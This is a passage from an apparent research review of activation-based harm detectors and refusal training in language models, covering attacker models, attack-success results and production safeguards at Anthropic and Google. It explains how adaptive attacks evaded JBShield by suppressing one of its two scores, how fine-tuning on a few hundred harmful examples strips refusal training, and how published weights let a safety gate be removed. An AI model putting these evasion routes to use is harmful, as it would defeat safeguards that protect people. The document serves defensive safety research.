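HARC can help only if a model recognises more harm than it refuses. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* supports this premise in OLMo-3. The experiment transferred increasingly large parts of the harm-related activations between matched prompts. The effect on the model's judgement of harm reached 0.66 on the study's scale, while the effect on refusal levelled off at about 0.25. Refusal therefore seems to use only part of the model's information about harm.

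In the same experiment, transferring the single component most closely aligned with harm had almost no effect on judgement or refusal. If recognition depends on several components together, HARC may miss much of it by training on one harm direction per position.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) challenges the premise. It compares internal harm detectors with the model's ordinary refusals, setting each detector to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refuses, because a detector can otherwise catch more harmful prompts simply by flagging more prompts of every kind. The detectors had no advantage in this comparison. If this also holds for jailbreaks, there would be little unused recognition for a gate or coupling to use, and HARC's gains would come mostly from new learning rather than from connecting two existing signals.

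An evaluation could also check whether refusals reflect recognition. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, judges separately whether a response shows awareness of the hazard and whether it refuses:

| | Refuses | Does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Shows awareness of the hazard | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance |
| Shows no awareness | Blind refusal | Deflection |

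If coupling works as intended, a model that used to recognise harm and comply anyway should now refuse because it recognises the harm. HARC's scores cannot distinguish these refusals from ones made without recognising the harm. The judge couldn't tell them apart using HARC's usual output either, because a stock apology doesn't show whether the model recognised the hazard. Training on refusals that give a reason would make the distinction testable.

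### Where coupling and separation conflict

A gated refusal head such as SafeSwitch's also makes refusal follow from harm recognition. It links the two with an explicit rule outside the model, whereas HARC trains the link into weights that every request uses.

An operator can adjust a gate without retraining, and the original model's answers stay the same whenever the gate is off. HARC only penalizes changes to ordinary answers, so they may still change, but it can correct unnecessary refusals, which a gate that only adds refusals cannot do.

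The two approaches conflict more seriously over the harm signal. A gate is useful against jailbreaks because recognition can stay high when refusal falls. HARC trains recognition and refusal to move together, and Chua and colleagues expect that an attack on one would have to suppress the other. This helps if suppressing both is harder, but if one change to the prompt lowers both, the attack also evades any detector that reads the harm signal. Running Latent Guard on the same jailbreaks before and after HARC would show whether coupling makes a detector less useful.

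Chowdhury and colleagues call for safeguards that keep harm-related information influencing the response. For roleplay, a gate could do this by reading the harm signal at the request, before it weakens, and coupling could do it by training the model to carry that signal into its response.

Neither group compared HARC directly with a gated refusal head. Both used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but with different attacks, judges and harmless prompts. The original Llama failed to answer 26.5% of the safe prompts in Han and colleagues' tests but refused 10.9% in Chua and colleagues' tests. These starting points are too far apart for the final figures to be comparable.

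A fair comparison would give both methods the same harmful requests and matched harmless ones. It would also include a third model trained on refusals with the KL term alone, since that already removes much of the over-refusal. The gate would need to read the request as well as the answer, and its threshold should be set so that all three systems refuse the same share of harmless prompts. Any remaining difference in harmful answers would then show whether it is better to train the link between harm recognition and refusal into the model or keep it outside, in the gate.

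## Attackers who adapt to the defence or can change the weights

The result of such a comparison would also depend on who is attacking. The last premise in the case for separation is that a separate component is harder to defeat than the refusal it supplements. That can be true for one attacker and false for another, so it helps to distinguish three:

- An attacker with fixed prompts reuses known jailbreaks and ignores the defence.
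- An adaptive attacker knows about the defence, or learns about it by trial and error, and designs prompts to get past it.
- An attacker with the weights can change the model, for example by fine-tuning it or deleting parts of it.

An adaptive attacker using a chat website sees only the answers, while one with a copy of the model can calculate how each change to a prompt would affect a detector's score, even without altering the weights.

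### Which attackers the methods have faced

The table shows which attackers the main methods have been tested against in published work. A dash means no known result, though one may have been overlooked.

| Method | Known jailbreaks | Attacks designed around the defence | Changes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled Refusal Training | Yes | — | — |
| DeepRefusal | Yes | — | New refusal direction computed and erased |
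| Extended refusals | — | — | New refusal direction computed and erased |
| Latent Guard | Yes | — | Harmful fine-tuning |
| SafeSwitch | Yes | — | — |
| Safe Transformer | Yes | — | — |
| Refusal tokens | — | — | — |
| HARC | Yes | Left to future work | Harmful fine-tuning |

The middle column is almost empty. The erasure tests come closest to filling it, because the attacker computes a new refusal direction from the defended model. Llama 2 with DeepRefusal withstood erasure of its old refusal direction much better than erasure of the new one.

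Even the first column can overstate what a test covered. Chua and colleagues tested HARC on 100 prompts from each attack's published set, without letting PAIR revise its prompts against HARC. HARC's low score for PAIR therefore shows how it handles finished prompts, and a live attack might do better. The researchers call these jailbreaks static and write that adaptive attacks need study before anyone makes strong claims about deployment.

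### How JBShield failed and what replaced it

JBShield, an activation-based defence, shows how much an adaptive test can change a defence's measured performance. It computes two directions from example prompts. One separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the other separates a known type of jailbreak from plain harmful requests. JBShield flags a prompt only if it scores above a threshold on both. A second component then steers the model's activations to make a safe answer more likely.

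JBShield's developers reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama 3 8B, including against an attack they had adapted to the defence. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a stronger attack. Their attacker could read the model's weights and JBShield's settings but could only add text to the prompt. Derya and Sunar then built a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), and attacked that too.

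| Defence | Attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| JBShield | Its developers' adaptive attack | 0% |
| JBShield, detector only | Stronger adaptive attack | 40.6%–53.4% (average 46.2%) |
| JBShield, with steering | Stronger adaptive attack | 23.5%–30.7% |
| RTV | The same attack | 0% |
| RTV | Attacks redesigned for RTV | 4%–7% |

The success rates for the stronger attack on JBShield leave out prompts for which the search produced no candidate. In the best setting, the search produced candidates for 88 of 100 prompts, so the 53.4% success rate means 47 successes in 100. Counting the omitted prompts as failures lowers the average across all five settings from 46.2% to about 43%. After recalibration with more or fewer examples, JBShield's detector still failed at rates from 43.6% to 64.1%.

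Derya and Sunar's first attack aimed only to weaken refusal, and it succeeded at most 6.1% of the time because JBShield detected nearly every prompt. If they had stopped there, their results would have suggested that JBShield was robust. A low success rate for an "adaptive" attack is therefore stronger evidence of robustness when the attackers have tried harder to break the defence.

JBShield's main weakness was that it required two high scores, so an attacker had to lower only one. In the successful attacks, the jailbreak score stayed high and the harm score fell below its threshold. SafeSwitch's gate has a similar rule, since it multiplies two probabilities and a low value for either keeps the refusal head off. JBShield's failure does not prove that SafeSwitch would fail too, but SafeSwitch needs to be tested against attacks that try to lower just one of its probabilities.

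In the earlier jailbreak studies, the harm signal often survived because no attacker had a reason to suppress it. Here the attacker had a reason to suppress the signal and managed to do so. However, JBShield measures its harm score at the final token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly refusal, so the score may mix harm and refusal. A harm signal measured at the end of the request itself might be harder to suppress.

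RTV looks for prompts that seem manipulated. It measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It then compares these with the usual pattern for harmless prompts and the usual pattern for plain harmful ones:

$$M(x) = \min\big(d_{\text{harmless}}(x),\; d_{\text{harmful}}(x)\big)$$

Each $d$ is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a prompt lies from the centre of a group relative to the group's spread. Suppose each prompt were described by one number instead of 15, and harmless prompts averaged −0.3 and harmful ones 0.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. A prompt at 0 would be three standard deviations from the harmless average and four from the harmful one, so $M$ would be 3. RTV flags a prompt if $M$ is above a threshold.

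A plain harmful request fits the harmful pattern, so RTV lets it through and relies on the model to refuse it. RTV could therefore supplement a model's refusals, but it could not gate a component meant to catch ordinary harmful requests.

With the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts built to defeat JBShield. With the threshold set to flag 1%, it caught 81% of them. The best attack redesigned for RTV needed about 13 times as many search steps and succeeded on 7 of 100 prompts. Derya and Sunar explain that the attacker's aims conflict, because weakening refusal moves the 15 numbers away from the harmless pattern.

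This is some of the most direct evidence that a separate component can be harder to defeat than refusal. The redesigned attacks overcame the model's own refusal about 95% of the time, but rarely got past the detector as well. However, the evidence covers only one model and one family of attacks, and the people who built the defence also designed the attacks, as with JBShield's original 0%.

RTV was also worse than JBShield at detecting some ordinary jailbreaks. It caught 58% of PAIR prompts, compared with JBShield's 77%, and 72% of AutoDAN prompts, compared with 97%, so someone trying to evade RTV might not need a specially designed attack. JBShield had an advantage, since it calibrates on 30 examples of each type of attack and assumes that the defender knows which type to expect.

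Other activation-based defences have failed under stronger testing. Derya and Sunar report that Bailey and colleagues bypassed several of them, including detectors that use Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Schwinn and Geisler reached 100% attack success against both published Circuit Breakers models. Their attack changes the numerical vectors that represent the input, which an ordinary chat user cannot do.

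### What harmful fine-tuning leaves intact

An attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model to comply with harmful requests instead of devising a clever prompt. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer other harmful requests, but the harm score that Latent Guard uses barely changed, so Latent Guard would still have flagged those requests.

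Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal direction, like harm recognition, was stable under fine-tuning. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning removes refusal and leaves recognition alone. They recomputed the direction after fine-tuning by comparing harmless requests with harmful ones that the model now answered. Adding it to other harmless requests still made the model refuse many of them, although the effect weakened slightly with more training examples.

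So the fine-tuned models still had a working refusal direction and answered anyway. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning may mostly add a stronger push to comply. If so, the stability of the harm signal doesn't give recognition an advantage over refusal, since both survive fine-tuning and neither controls the answer.

Zhao and colleagues call their attack narrow, and they also did not design it to evade the detector. The training examples rewarded compliance but did not reward changes to the model's harm score. An attacker who knew about Latent Guard could try to change that score as well, and this experiment did not test whether that would work.

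Chua and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained with different defences on harmful examples and measured attack success every 20 steps. HARC's protection disappeared within about 160 examples, roughly as fast as the protection from ordinary supervised training. Circuit Breakers gave partial protection up to about 400 examples. Attack success against RepBend stayed at zero, but only because that model already refused nearly everything.

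Chua and colleagues argue that HARC is easy to undo because it changes only a small part of the activations, which is also why it does little damage to ordinary abilities. This is plausible, but their comparison is weak evidence for it. RepBend's result doesn't help in judging durability, so Circuit Breakers is the only broader method left to compare with HARC, and the two differ in many other ways.

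The difference between 160 and 400 examples matters little in practice, because either number is easy to collect. An attacker could also use this kind of training against extended refusals, which survive the erasure of a refusal direction.

### Hosted models and published weights

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and users can send it only text. The provider's software controls whether the gate runs and which output head the model uses. A user may still get past the gate with a clever prompt, but cannot switch it off.

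When a model's weights are published, users run the software themselves and can leave out SafeSwitch's probes and refusal head. This takes no training and leaves the original model that SafeSwitch was meant to improve.

Building the switch into the network doesn't solve this problem, because anyone running Safe Transformer can set its safety bit to "answer" by hand.

Training refusal into the shared weights at least forces an attacker to do some work, though HARC's results suggest not much. Chua and colleagues themselves recommend the method mainly for models that users can reach only through a provider. For published weights, the choice between a separate component and shared weights matters less than it first appears, because neither has been shown to withstand training on a few hundred harmful examples without making the model refuse almost everything.

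Some providers let customers fine-tune a model that the provider still hosts, which is an important intermediate case. These customers can use training data to weaken the model's refusals, but they cannot remove a detector that the provider runs. Latent Guard's stability after fine-tuning would be most useful here, as long as customers could not find training data that also changed the harm score.

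### Separate safeguards in deployed models

Developers of hosted models already run detectors apart from the model's own refusals. The most detailed account comes from Anthropic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its two stages, a probe and a classifier, work together as follows:

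1. A linear probe reads the model's activations at every layer and scores each exchange as the model writes its answer.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange too.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

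The probe has to judge an answer before it is finished, but its training labels say only whether a whole exchange is harmful. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving those beginnings a low score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token by the probe's own score there:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell(y, \bar{z}_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}}}$$

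Here $y$ is the label, $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens. If the scores at three points in a harmful exchange were −2, −2 and 3, the last would get about 99% of the weight, so the probe could score the opening as harmless with almost no increase in loss. The averaging keeps a single alarming word from triggering the probe. In tests on saved jailbreaks, the probe did best with both changes.

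For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would do without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% overall, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. As in TrajGuard, the activations were useful mainly for deciding when to run a closer check.

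Anthropic also paid people to attack this system and three earlier ones. Participants looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
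|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: prompt and answer judged separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Judging the whole exchange clearly helped, but it is uncertain whether the probe improved robustness any further. The 198,000 attempts produced one vulnerability. At the previous system's rate they would have produced 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The saving in compute is much clearer, since the system with the probe uses roughly an eighth as much as the previous one.

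Separate evidence suggests that reading activations helps because activation probes and text classifiers miss different things. On saved jailbreaks, the probe and the external classifier made more independent errors than two external classifiers did, and combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, no participant found a strategy that got the final system to answer all eight questions. No participant had found one for the earlier two-classifier system either, but experts outside the paid programme later broke it using automated tools and considerable effort. The published figures for the final system come from the same kind of paid testing, so they are good evidence that it resists moderately determined attackers and weaker evidence that it resists the best ones.

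Getting past a safeguard can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues took two strategies that had worked against the previous generation of safeguards and tested them on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one strategy and to 32.3% with the other. An attack success rate that counts any harmful answer would not reflect this drop, which matters most for tasks where a wrong detail makes the answer useless.

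Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more cautious. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), they developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes now used in Gemini. They write that current training does not make refusal robust enough to rely on alone, and that their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

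Much of their work dealt with the ordinary problem that probes trained on short prompts do badly on long ones. Averaging over a long document can hide one harmful passage, so one of their designs uses the highest-scoring tokens instead. Doda's probes used a similar method and flagged every safe prompt in XSTest, but they had been trained only on final tokens. Google's were trained on whole prompts, including harmless ones chosen to resemble attacks, which probably explains much of the difference.

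Like Anthropic, Google combined a probe with a language model. The probe classifies clear positives and clear negatives itself and sends uncertain cases to the language model. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margin of uncertainty was wide.

The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Google's probes read only the prompt, while Anthropic's system also reads the answer, where the harm signal tends to return. The attacks were also judged by different standards, and getting detailed answers to most of eight questions is harder than getting one prompt past a detector.

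Both are good evidence that detection can work as a separate part of a large hosted system, at low cost and with few interruptions for ordinary users. The flag rates are low partly because the targets are weapons and cyberattacks, which make up a small share of what people ask about. SafeSwitch's gate tries to recognise every kind of harm, and it raised far more false alarms.

Neither account tests a refusal head. When Anthropic's system flags an exchange, it blocks the rest of the answer, and blocking requires no weights trained to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, as future work, using the classifiers' signals to help choose each token, which would be much closer to SafeSwitch's design.
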